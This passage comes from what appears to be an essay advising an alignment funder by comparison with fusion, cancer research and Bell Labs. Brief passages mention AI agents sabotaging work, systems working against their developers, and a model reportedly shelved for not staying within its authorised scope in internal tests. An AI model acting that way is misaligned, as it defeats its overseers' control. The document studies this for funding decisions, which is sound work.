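Lack of money explains why the United States had no demonstration plant in 1998. It explains much less about delays in projects that governments did fund, such as ITER and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel to compress it. In 2004 Dean expected NIF to attempt ignition around 2010. In December 2022 it became the first site to achieve ignition, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. Both projects had billions of dollars to spend and still ran about a decade or more behind schedule, so the work was harder than the planners thought.

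World spending gives a rougher check on whether fusion was underfunded. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* puts the department's fusion spending from 1978 to 2023 at $27 billion, while the aggressive plan would have cost more than $50 billion at 2023 prices. But ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States did only a third of the world's fusion work. If that share held, the world has probably spent as much as the plan required and still has no fusion power plant. This is weak evidence against underfunding as the explanation, because the money was spread over a longer period and many overlapping national programmes, and much of it went to keeping laboratories open.

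The effect of concentration is hardest to judge because nobody built the rival designs at full scale. A funder who backed only tokamaks would have missed the first ignition, which NIF achieved with lasers. Laser fusion did well mainly because the nuclear weapons programme wanted it for its own purposes, much as neural networks survived in psychology and neuroscience. But ignition is a long way from a power plant. The successful shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

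So either difficulty or underfunding alone would probably have caused a long delay. Concentration may have lengthened the delay, but there is little evidence that it did.

### Private companies try the other designs

Private companies are now running something like the missing experiment. In a survey of 56 of them, reported in Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026), 48 percent use magnetic confinement, which includes tokamaks, 21 percent use inertial methods such as lasers, and the rest use hybrids and other designs. Companies have raised 14.24 billion dollars in six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

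If a neglected design had been close to working in the 1980s, this money might have revealed it by now. The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026) reports that no company had reached breakeven as of June 2026. In August, Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) still described NIF as the only machine to have produced net fusion energy. Most of these firms are young, so it is too soon to rule their designs out.

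Shankland was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has attracted the most money and is building a tokamak. By July it had raised 4 billion dollars and its machine was about 80 percent complete, with no finishing date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company hopes to succeed with a much smaller tokamak than ITER by using magnets made from high-temperature superconductors. Physicists discovered those materials in 1986, so no budget in 1976 could have paid for these magnets.

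Helion, which uses a more unusual design, once said that its Polaris prototype could produce net electricity as soon as 2024. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could be less than the machine consumes. Helion also planned for its first power plant to produce electricity by 2028. On its website, the company now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them.

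Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question the design. Timothée Nicolas argues that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses, and Karl Lackner doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates assume and does so before the nuclei cool. A funder can't settle that dispute from outside, but it can write the definition of success into the grant so that nobody can change it later.

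### A cure by 1976

In 1970 Congress passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, in time for the country's 200th birthday. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The Act set no date for a cure. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1976. Some biologists objected to the effort. Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist, compared it to trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

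John Bailar and Elaine Smith reviewed the results of the War on Cancer in *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986). They thought the best single measure was the death rate from all cancers, adjusted for the ageing of the population. Because this rate had risen between 1950 and 1982, they concluded that the country was losing the war and recommended moving research from treatment to prevention.

They acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers. Treatments were curing most children with the most common type of childhood leukaemia and most young men with testicular cancer. Critics also pointed out that lung cancer accounted for the overall rise in the cancer death rate, and that the rate for all other cancers combined had fallen.

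The cancer death rate peaked in 1991, five years after the article and 20 years after the Act. By 2023 it had fallen by 34 percent, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026*. About 4.8 million fewer people died of cancer than if the rate had stayed at its peak, though cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year.

### What brought the deaths down

In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975–2020* (2024), Katrina Goddard and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how many deaths from five cancers each type of effort averted. They compared actual deaths with the number expected if nothing had improved since 1975.

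| Cancer | Deaths averted | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking (98%) |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment (75%) |
| Bowel | 0.94 million | Screening and removal of early growths (79%) |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | Screening (56%) |
| Cervix | 0.16 million | Screening and removal of early growths (100%) |

Altogether, less smoking accounts for about 57 percent of the deaths averted, screening for 23 percent and treatment for 20 percent. Treatment's share would be larger if the study had included leukaemia, lymphoma and melanoma. Even so, Bailar and Smith were largely right about prevention.

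Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General endorsed that conclusion in 1964. So more than half of the benefit came from acting on something scientists knew before the War on Cancer began. The foundation with 20 million dollars could check whether AI companies are failing to use safeguards that already work, since getting companies to use them might help sooner than new research.

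### The virus programme

In 1964, the National Cancer Institute began an especially large programme to find viruses that cause human cancer. Viruses were known to cause cancer in chickens and mice, and if they also caused most human cancers, a vaccine might prevent those cancers. In *The Emperor of All Maladies* (2010), the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee puts the programme's cost at nearly 500 million dollars. A 1974 review led by the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised the programme for giving contracts to a small circle of researchers.

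The programme didn't find a virus behind most human cancers, but it supplied laboratories with viruses, enzymes and money. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco were among those who benefited. They studied a chicken virus with a gene, *src*, that makes cells cancerous:

1. They made a DNA copy of the virus's genes.
2. They removed every part that matched a mutant virus unable to cause tumours, which left mostly *src*.
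3. They tested whether this piece would pair with DNA from healthy chickens, and it did.

In 1976 they reported that the virus had picked up its cancer gene from a bird's own cells. Healthy cells therefore carry genes that can cause cancer when something alters them. Biologists later found many such genes in people, and drug companies developed treatments that target them. One of these, imatinib, was approved in 2001 and transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia.

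The original idea was also partly right. Harald zur Hausen in Germany, working outside the programme, linked human papillomavirus to cervical cancer in the 1980s, and a vaccine followed in 2006. The programme failed in its search for a vaccine by the late 1970s. Judged after 30 years, though, it was probably a good investment, although biologists might have found *src* in normal cells without it.

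### How often missions miss their dates

The two missions provide a list of hopes to compare with what happened.

| Year | Hope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Conquer cancer by 1976 | Death rate rose until 1991 |
| 1976 | Fusion demonstration plant by 1998, with aggressive funding | No funding on that scale, and no plant |
| 1980s | Halve the cancer death rate by 2000 | Fell about 4 percent from 1980 |
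| 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | About 600,000 US deaths in 2015 |
| 2004 | Ignition at NIF around 2010 | Achieved in 2022 |
| 2016 | First plasma at ITER in 2025 | Operation now due in 2034 |

The table can't show how often missions in general miss their target dates, because fusion and cancer research were included for having missed theirs. The dates also differ in kind, since some were slogans and others were engineering schedules. The Apollo programme reached the moon on time, and the Human Genome Project finished two years early. Their leaders already understood the basic principles and could measure how much work remained. Alignment researchers mostly can't measure this, so a funder should expect their schedules to slip like the ones in the table.

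The survey of fusion companies suggests that optimism about fusion can last for years. In 2021, more than two-thirds of them expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s, and in 2026, 71 percent did. The companies need investors, so their answers are a poor substitute for an independent forecast.

### The cost of being late

Delaying a cancer treatment loses only the benefit it would have had during the delay. For example, a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year would save 400,000 lives within the first 50 years if it arrived after ten years, and 300,000 if it arrived after 20, so the extra decade of delay reduces the benefit by a quarter.

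Now suppose an alignment method is useful only if it arrives before very capable AI. A funder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such AI is more than ten years away and a 20 percent chance that it is more than 20 years away. If the same decade's delay moves the method from year ten to year 20, its chance of being useful falls from 50 to 20 percent, and it loses 60 percent of its expected benefit. Late work still has some value while the deadline is uncertain, but a history of missions that eventually succeeded is much less reassuring for alignment than for medicine.

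By-products can also arrive too late. The virus programme's most valuable results reached patients decades later and did not help people who needed a vaccine in 1980.

### One problem or many

Supporters of the 1971 Act often spoke of cancer as one disease with one cure. It is actually hundreds of diseases, and the table of averted deaths shows how differently they responded. This made the original goal unrealistic, but it also made partial success valuable, because a cure for testicular cancer saves lives even if nobody can treat pancreatic cancer.

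ERDA listed 21 elements that a fusion power plant needs all at once, including plasma heating, materials that withstand neutrons, tritium handling and reasonable costs. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance of having all 21 by then would be 0.95²¹, or 34 percent, so the plant would probably be late even though each element was likely to be on time.

Alignment resembles both cancer research and fusion. Reducing flattery or blocking a type of jailbreak makes today's models better even if other faults remain, just as curing one cancer helps even if others remain. Keeping control of a system that might work against its developers is more like fusion, because the system could exploit the one weakness they missed. Progress on the first kind of problem may be poor evidence of progress on the second, as cures for rare cancers in the 1970s were poor evidence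 about the overall death rate. Bailar and Smith could measure that rate, but nobody has an equivalent figure for alignment.

The foundation could ask each applicant what their method would achieve if no other agenda succeeded. A method that catches sabotage by current agents may be useful within a year. One that needs five other breakthroughs could still be worth funding, but the foundation should treat its schedule like ERDA's, as conditional on everything else arriving on time.

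## Bell Labs and research inside companies

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, had steady funding for nearly sixty years, whereas fusion budgets rose and fell with the energy crisis. Its admirers often cite it to show what a company can achieve by paying for research with no immediate use. It is also an obvious precedent for alignment, because AI companies employ many alignment researchers.

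### A few pennies from each call

In the early 1950s the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. It bought its equipment from AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric, which relied on research by Bell Labs. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn an agreed return, so callers paid for the research. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* calls this a built-in "R&D tax". In 1974 Bell Labs spent over $500 million on non-military research and development, about 2 percent of AT&T's revenue.

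*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950. A third were professional scientists and engineers, about 1 percent of the US total. By 1982 it had more than 25,000 staff, 3,300 of them with doctorates, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, a trade-press article. Most of the staff developed equipment. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), an account by a former staff member, puts the research department at only a tenth of the organisation.

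When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones. Its first head of research planned to cover physics, chemistry, mathematics, and even psychology and meteorology. AT&T was so large that some part of it could probably use almost any discovery. Even so, a government investigation in 1934 found that Bell used fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

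The breadth also produced results. Researchers at Bell Labs started radio astronomy and information theory, and built the first practical solar cell and the Unix operating system. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) counts nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards for work done there.

### How the transistor came about

The transistor, Bell's best-known invention, began with a practical problem. Amplifiers for long-distance calls used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. By the early 1930s a department of 200 people was working to improve the tubes, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, but nobody understood their physics well. After the Second World War a small group looked for a replacement made from semiconductors, materials such as germanium that conduct electricity better than glass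 but worse than copper.

1. In 1945 William Shockley designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor. It didn't work.
2. In 1946 John Bardeen, a theorist, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field.
3. Bardeen and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, studied these surfaces. In December 1947 they pressed two gold contacts against a piece of germanium and got an amplified signal.
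4. Shockley worked out a sturdier design, and Bell announced a working version in 1951.

Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, used this history to study how an industrial laboratory divides its effort. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* concludes from it that neither the work nor the researchers fit neatly into "basic" or "applied". A funder might have given up when Shockley's design failed if it wanted only an amplifier, or stopped at Bardeen's explanation if it wanted only theory.

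Bell may not have brought the transistor forward by much. Two physicists working near Paris made a similar device independently in 1948.

Bell's researchers also worked close to the factories. In 1982, about 30 percent of the laboratory's staff were based at Western Electric plants. Alignment teams inside AI companies have a similar advantage, which let Wen and colleagues check their agents' method on a commercial model. An outside group might have published the encouraging result from the small models without learning that it didn't clearly carry over to the commercial one.

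### Opening the patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up AT&T. While the case was pending, Bell began licensing its transistor patents to other companies for an advance payment of $25,000. In 1952 it also held a nine-day course for over 100 people from almost 40 companies. According to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), Bell did this because managers didn't want to draw attention to AT&T's market power and engineers hoped to learn from other companies' improvements.

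Inventions that built on the transistor patents then increased sharply and came from a more varied group of inventors. Inventors who had attended the course increased their output most relative to their earlier patenting, but people who hadn't attended produced most of the extra inventions. A later cut in royalties made no further difference.

The case ended in 1956 with a settlement that did not break up AT&T but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents, almost all for free. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with similar ones from other owners and found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier working paper version of the study (2017), they estimated that other companies' citations of Bell patents increased by 17 percent over the first five years. The increase was 32 percent for start-ups and individual inventors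 and about 6 percent for large, old companies.

AT&T's continued control of the market likely explains the lack of effect in telecommunications. Its operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival could use Bell's ideas but had almost nobody to sell to.

Outside alignment researchers can be in a similar position when a company publishes a method but keeps the model private. They can test the method on open models, but not on the systems that matter most. Before funding such work, the foundation with 20 million dollars could ask which models applicants need and whether a company has agreed to provide them.

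### After the monopoly

A second lawsuit did break up the Bell System in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared telecommunications with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. Telecommunications patents by American inventors rose 19 percent relative to the comparison group, with an interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's patents fell by 24 percent, but the number of its most important inventions did not fall.

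The new patents were also more diverse. The US Patent Office sorts inventions into narrow categories, and the number of categories with at least one new patent rose by 8.9 percent. More patents would fill more categories even if inventors were no more adventurous. But the text of the new patents was also less similar to that of earlier patents, so some of the increase in diversity is probably real.

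Patents are a poor measure of research that might take decades to become useful. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* argues that AT&T's monopoly let managers support such work, and that they lost the stable funding for it after 1984.

Other companies retreated from science too. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that publications by company scientists declined between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries, although science remained useful for invention. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and to companies doing business in fewer areas. Brookings' *The consequences of cutting corporate R&D budgets* reports that basic research's share of private research spending fell by about half between 1989 and 2007, as companies relied more on outside science.

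A company with fewer products can use fewer unexpected discoveries, so it has less reason to pay for them. AI companies will probably keep funding alignment research that makes their products better, but a mathematical theory of agency may not improve any product. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a gap of this kind, listing problems its alignment team would like outsiders to work on, many of which the team lacks the capacity to pursue. One is automatically detecting when a strong model understands something that a weaker one doesn't.

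### Findings the parent company disliked

In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a telephone answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic storage, according to Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*. Managers thought the knowledge that a conversation could be recorded would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company archives in the 1990s.

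The sixty years in Gizmodo's title is how long the research stayed secret, but Americans got the technology sooner. According to Communications of the ACM, magnetic tape reached the United States through German imports after the war, and answering machines that used magnetic recording went on sale there in 1953. The delay was probably between one and two decades, and it ended because someone outside AT&T's control had developed the same technology.

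AT&T delayed other inventions as well. Butler, a historian of Western Electric, wrote in a reply in the same magazine that the monopoly often waited to introduce its innovations so that it could earn an adequate return (*Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, 2010). The monopoly that funded AT&T's long-term research also gave the company a reason to hold back some of the results.

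Exxon let its researchers continue. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked every available projection that the oil company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003, including some from outside models. Most were consistent with the warming that followed, and they were at least as skilful as independent projections. But Supran says in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) that the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models.

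ExxonMobil says its critics have accused it falsely. Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has publicly condemned the company, so they aren't neutral. But anyone can compare the company's projections with temperature records, so that part of the study doesn't depend on the researchers' motives.

Exxon's scientists also published in journals, but the company told the public something different. An AI company could likewise publish the work of an excellent alignment team and still play down the results to customers or legislators. A funder who looks only at the quality of the papers wouldn't notice this.

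Nobody can use these two cases to estimate how often companies ignore unwelcome research. They became known because someone found internal documents, and historians rarely study companies that quietly act on bad news.

### Alignment teams in 2026

AI companies share Bell's advantage of access, but they work under much more commercial pressure.

| | Bell Labs around 1950 | Alignment teams in AI companies in 2026 |
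|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Telephone users, through regulated prices | Customers and investors |
| Competition | Very little in telephones | Several companies racing to release better models |
| Special access | The telephone network and its factories | Unreleased models and the systems that train them |
| Publication | Managers decided, and courts later opened the patents | Managers decide |

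Recent decisions suggest that internal safety findings can still work against a company's commercial interests. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. AT&T, by contrast, had stopped research to protect its product.

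The decision came two months after the July break-in, when many outsiders were watching OpenAI. It is hard to know whether the tests would have been enough in a year with less outside attention.

Competition has also weakened at least one safety commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, since a company that stops alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead. But it means a worrying result from the alignment team may not be enough to halt development. Bell's managers had no rival close enough to force such a choice.

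Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore or misreport such a result. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September to having them work inside the company, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. How much these promises help depends on their terms. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is in much the same position as Exxon's scientists were. The foundation could pay evaluators' salaries, so that they don't depend on the company they are judging, and require that they be free to publish their conclusions.

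### More diversity or more copies

The breakup of the Bell System suggests that several companies explore more approaches than a single company does. But the companies that entered the market after the breakup could profit from selling something different, while AI companies sell similar products and need many of the same safeguards.

Suppose four companies each have five alignment teams. At every company, three of the teams work on the same three agendas, because every product needs them, and the other two work on agendas unique to that company. The industry then has 20 teams working on 11 agendas. That is more than the five agendas at any one company, but nine of the teams duplicate an agenda that another team already covers.

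The real proportion of duplicates could well be higher, because so much of the companies' alignment effort seems to go into iterative alignment.

Duplicated research is useful when it serves as replication. If two companies test the same method on their own models and both publish, readers learn whether the result depends on one model. But if the first company abandons a method without saying so, the second may spend six months finding out that it doesn't work. The foundation could pay for a shared record of failed methods, though companies would contribute only if they thought it revealed little to rivals.

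Having several companies also protects unwelcome findings only when the companies' interests differ. German manufacturers had no reason to keep magnetic tape away from American telephone users. An AI company might gladly publish evidence that a rival's safeguard fails, but every company would lose money if researchers showed that a safeguard they all rely on will stop working on the next generation of models. Adding a fifth company wouldn't help much with this, so whether shared safeguards will keep working is a good question for the foundation to pay outsiders to study.

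## What the fields agree on and what to do when they conflict

Some of the advice that the ten fields give funders conflicts. One way to decide which advice to follow is to score each field on the seven features that could change a funder's decision. In the table, a 2 means the field closely resembles the hardest part of alignment on that feature. The hardest part is keeping control of systems more capable than today's. A 1 means a partial resemblance, and a 0 means little or none.

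| Field | Feedback | Opponent | Showing absence | Deadline | Unknown principles | Funders | Changing object | Total | Advice to a funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early molecular biology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Share test materials, and have independent teams check the same claims |
| Drug development | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Back projects with different assumptions, and improve the tests |
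| Neural networks before 2012 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Keep a few neglected approaches alive cheaply |
| Theoretical physics | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Pay for rival theories and for criticism |
| Climate modelling | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Let groups choose their methods, but give them the same tests |
| Cryptography | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Attack many designs, then keep survivors that rest on different assumptions |
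| Computer security | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Don't trust a defence until outsiders have attacked it |
| Wartime research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Start several paths at once, then concentrate |
| Fusion and cancer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Expect delays, and use what already works |
| Bell Labs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Pay outsiders for work that companies would neglect or hide |

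These scores are rough judgements, and another person could easily move any of them by a point. Cryptography, for example, gets only 1 for opponents because a cipher can't detect when it is being tested. It gets 2 for its deadline because cryptographers have to finish before somebody builds a large quantum computer, and the date of that is uncertain.

Computer security is the closest match, with 10 points out of 14. Molecular biology and the bomb project, two of the best-known precedents, score only 3. But the totals count every feature equally, and there is no good reason to think the features matter equally. A funder who cared only about feedback and the deadline would rank climate modelling and cryptography first and security joint sixth.

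### Where most of them agree

The most common advice is to start with several approaches and narrow them down once a test can distinguish them. The bomb project did this with its two plutonium designs, NIST did it with ciphers, and the 1976 fusion plan was to do the same with reactors.

The advice depends on having a good test. Alignment researchers have good tests for some jailbreaks but almost none for methods meant to control much more capable systems. A funder who backs only a few of those methods early on is mostly choosing by reputation, as physics departments may have done with string theory.

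Drug development, climate modeling and cryptography all give reasons to count the different assumptions behind projects instead of the projects themselves. In several fields, better tests or independent checks would probably have helped more than extra candidates. A funder could act on both points without deciding which field is most like alignment research.

Still, agreement among ten fields is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of these histories come from American science since 1930, and the US government paid for much of the work on the bomb, fusion, cancer and early neural networks. Some of what the fields have in common may reflect how Americans do research. The ten are also all fields that people remember, so the shared advice may leave out whatever the forgotten fields had in common.

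### Where they split

The fields disagree most clearly about how long to keep funding something that isn't working. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun bomb within days, and a drug company with many projects does well to stop the weak ones early. The same rule would have stopped funding for neural networks in 1970 and again in the 1990s. Measurements of plutonium showed that the gun could never work, whereas the failures of early neural networks mostly showed that computers were too slow.

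Team size is another disagreement. The bomb needed enormous plants, while phage experiments were cheap and quick.

Shared standards helped phage researchers and climate modellers. In adversarial machine learning they kept much of the field working towards a partly wrong target.

### Twelve teams and two plans

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one of these disagreements. A funder with twelve equally good teams is choosing between a concentrated plan, which puts four teams on each of three agendas, and a spread plan, which puts one team on each of twelve.

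If alignment is like the bomb project, scale matters a lot. Suppose an agenda then has a 20 percent chance of success with four teams and only 1 percent with one. If alignment is more like early molecular biology, extra teams add little, and the main difficulty is that nobody knows which agenda will succeed. Suppose the chances are then 8 percent with four teams and 5 percent with one.

| | Concentrated plan | Spread plan |
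|---|---|---|
| Scale matters | 1 − 0.80³ = 49% | 1 − 0.99¹² = 11% |
| The winner is unknown | 1 − 0.92³ = 22% | 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% |

Either plan can be more than twice as good as the other. If the funder gives a weight of *w* to the view that scale matters, the concentrated plan wins when

49*w* + 22(1 − *w*) > 11*w* + 46(1 − *w*)

which happens once *w* is above about 39 percent. Two funders who put it at 30 and 50 percent would choose opposite plans, although they hardly disagree. Nobody can measure *w* for alignment accurately enough to say which of them is right.

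The threshold depends on the assumptions. Suppose the three large agendas all depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, and the twelve small ones don't. The concentrated plan's chances fall to 39 and 18 percent, and it is now the better choice only if *w* is above about 51 percent. A funder may learn more from asking which assumptions the large agendas share than from arguing further about the Manhattan Project.

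### How the choice of class sets the odds

The estimated chance of a breakthrough in time depends even more on which field is used for comparison. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) develops a method for estimating when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and for no more money. The method can also be applied to other research goals.

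Davidson's method treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases starts with a 50 percent chance of success on the first attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that under this rule, the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to start AI research would have had to give AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson instead bases the first-year chance on past projects that seem similar.

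In the simplest version of his method, let *b* be 1/(first-year chance) − 1. After *n* failed years, the chance of failing again next year is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1), and the year after that it is (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2). When these fractions are multiplied together over *m* years, nearly everything cancels, leaving (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within those *m* years is therefore

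*m* ÷ (*b* + *n* + *m*)

With a first-year chance of 1/300 and a start in 1956, this gives about a 4 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, as Davidson reports. His overall central estimate was 8 percent. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had already become, so these figures are not a current forecast.

Now apply the formula to alignment, again with invented numbers. Suppose the deadline is ten years away.

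| First-year chance | No failed years yet | After 10 failed years | After 25 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| 1/20 | 34% | 26% | 19% |

After ten years without success, someone who started from 1/300 expects a 3 percent chance of success, and someone who started from 1/20 expects a 26 percent chance. Those ten years have done little to bring their forecasts closer. The more optimistic person would need to see 290 years of failure before their forecast fell to 3 percent.

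For AGI, Davidson preferred first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thought anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify, so 1/20 is well outside his range. But he was choosing a reference class for AGI, not for alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly engineering, as building the atomic bomb was by 1943, might defend a higher figure, while someone who compares it to fusion would want a lower one.

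The other inputs matter less, though they aren't trivial. One setting controls how fast failures lower the estimate. In Epoch AI's example, 100 failures lower an estimate of 1/100 to 1/200 with Davidson's usual setting, but only to 1/110 with a slower one. Measuring attempts by the growth in researchers' total working time, instead of by calendar years, raised Davidson's central estimate from 4 to 8 percent. In alignment, that choice would matter more if AI agents quickly added a lot of useful research.

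A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that it makes no sense to give a probability to a "first trial" in a field with no clear beginning. That objection is too strong if the aim is only to see what a comparison implies, but it is a good reason not to treat the answer as a measurement.

### Reference-class tennis

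People who start from different reference classes can argue for years without settling anything, each side answering the other's historical comparison with one of its own. This kind of dispute is called reference-class tennis.

Yudkowsky used the phrase in a 2012 online exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that people might build advanced AI as a tool that gives advice, the way Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky replied that everybody has a favourite comparison. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips.

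He listed three signs that people are playing:

- There are many possible classes, and everyone prefers a different one.
- The new case differs more from the members of the class than they differ from one another.
- People cite the class to end the discussion, as though things always turn out that way.

The first two signs fit arguments about alignment research uncomfortably well. A bomb plant and a fusion reactor are more like each other than either is like a language model.

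One reader replied that Yudkowsky had found a way to win the game "while pretending you are not even playing", by putting AI in the class of things that people should reason about in detail, ignoring how similar things had turned out. Another objection was that his definition made the players wrong from the start, so nobody would admit to playing.

The retort is fair, because detailed reasoning has a track record too. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites psychologists who found that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of a plan. He also notes that the best forecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust it. But these findings come from questions whose answers were later known, and many of those questions had a more obvious reference class than alignment does.

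Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. He collected several reference classes for the risk that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, and got starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is very wide, but readers can see which comparisons lead to high or low estimates. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, gave low estimates, while the effect of newly intelligent species on other species gave much higher ones.

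Even within one class, the method of averaging made a large difference. For the species comparison, the ordinary weighted average was 6.7 percent, more than ten times the geometric average of 0.5 percent. The geometric average gives less influence to a few high values.

### Who founds new fields

An online dispute shows how people start trading rival comparisons, and how they might stop. It was about why students and other young people founded AI safety research around 2000. One participant wasn't surprised. He thought that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers have more to lose and think in established ways. That would give a funder a reason to back newcomers.

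Another participant replied that much more established researchers had founded every field he could think of. He listed cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory. He admitted that all five were narrow and mathematical when they began, unlike AI safety. A third person pointed out that Gregory Chaitin was quite young when he helped invent algorithmic information theory.

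Most of these fields offer examples to either side, because both early-career and established researchers did important work in them. When they worked on public-key cryptography, Martin Hellman was a professor and Ralph Merkle was a student. Alan Turing was 24 when he published his theory of computing machines, but John von Neumann was already famous when he and Oskar Morgenstern wrote their book on game theory. In molecular biology, James Watson was 25 when he and Francis Crick proposed the double helix, while Oswald Avery was 66 when he published his work on DNA.

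The two sides could agree on what counts as a founder and an outsider. They could then take a list of fields that neither side chose, such as every subject that gained its own journal between 1950 and 2000, and count how many were founded by outsiders.

Even that count wouldn't quite answer the funder's question, because it would leave out people who tried to found a field and failed. Nobody seems to have a list of them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 8,000 established researchers and 1,000 outsiders tried to found fields, and the established researchers founded 80 while the outsiders founded 20. The outsiders would have been the better bet, because 2 percent of them succeeded, compared with 1 percent of the established researchers.

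### Barnett's case against analogies

Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who faulted Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables, had argued more broadly in 2024 that writers on AI risk often use analogies as arguments, although the analogies show almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave.

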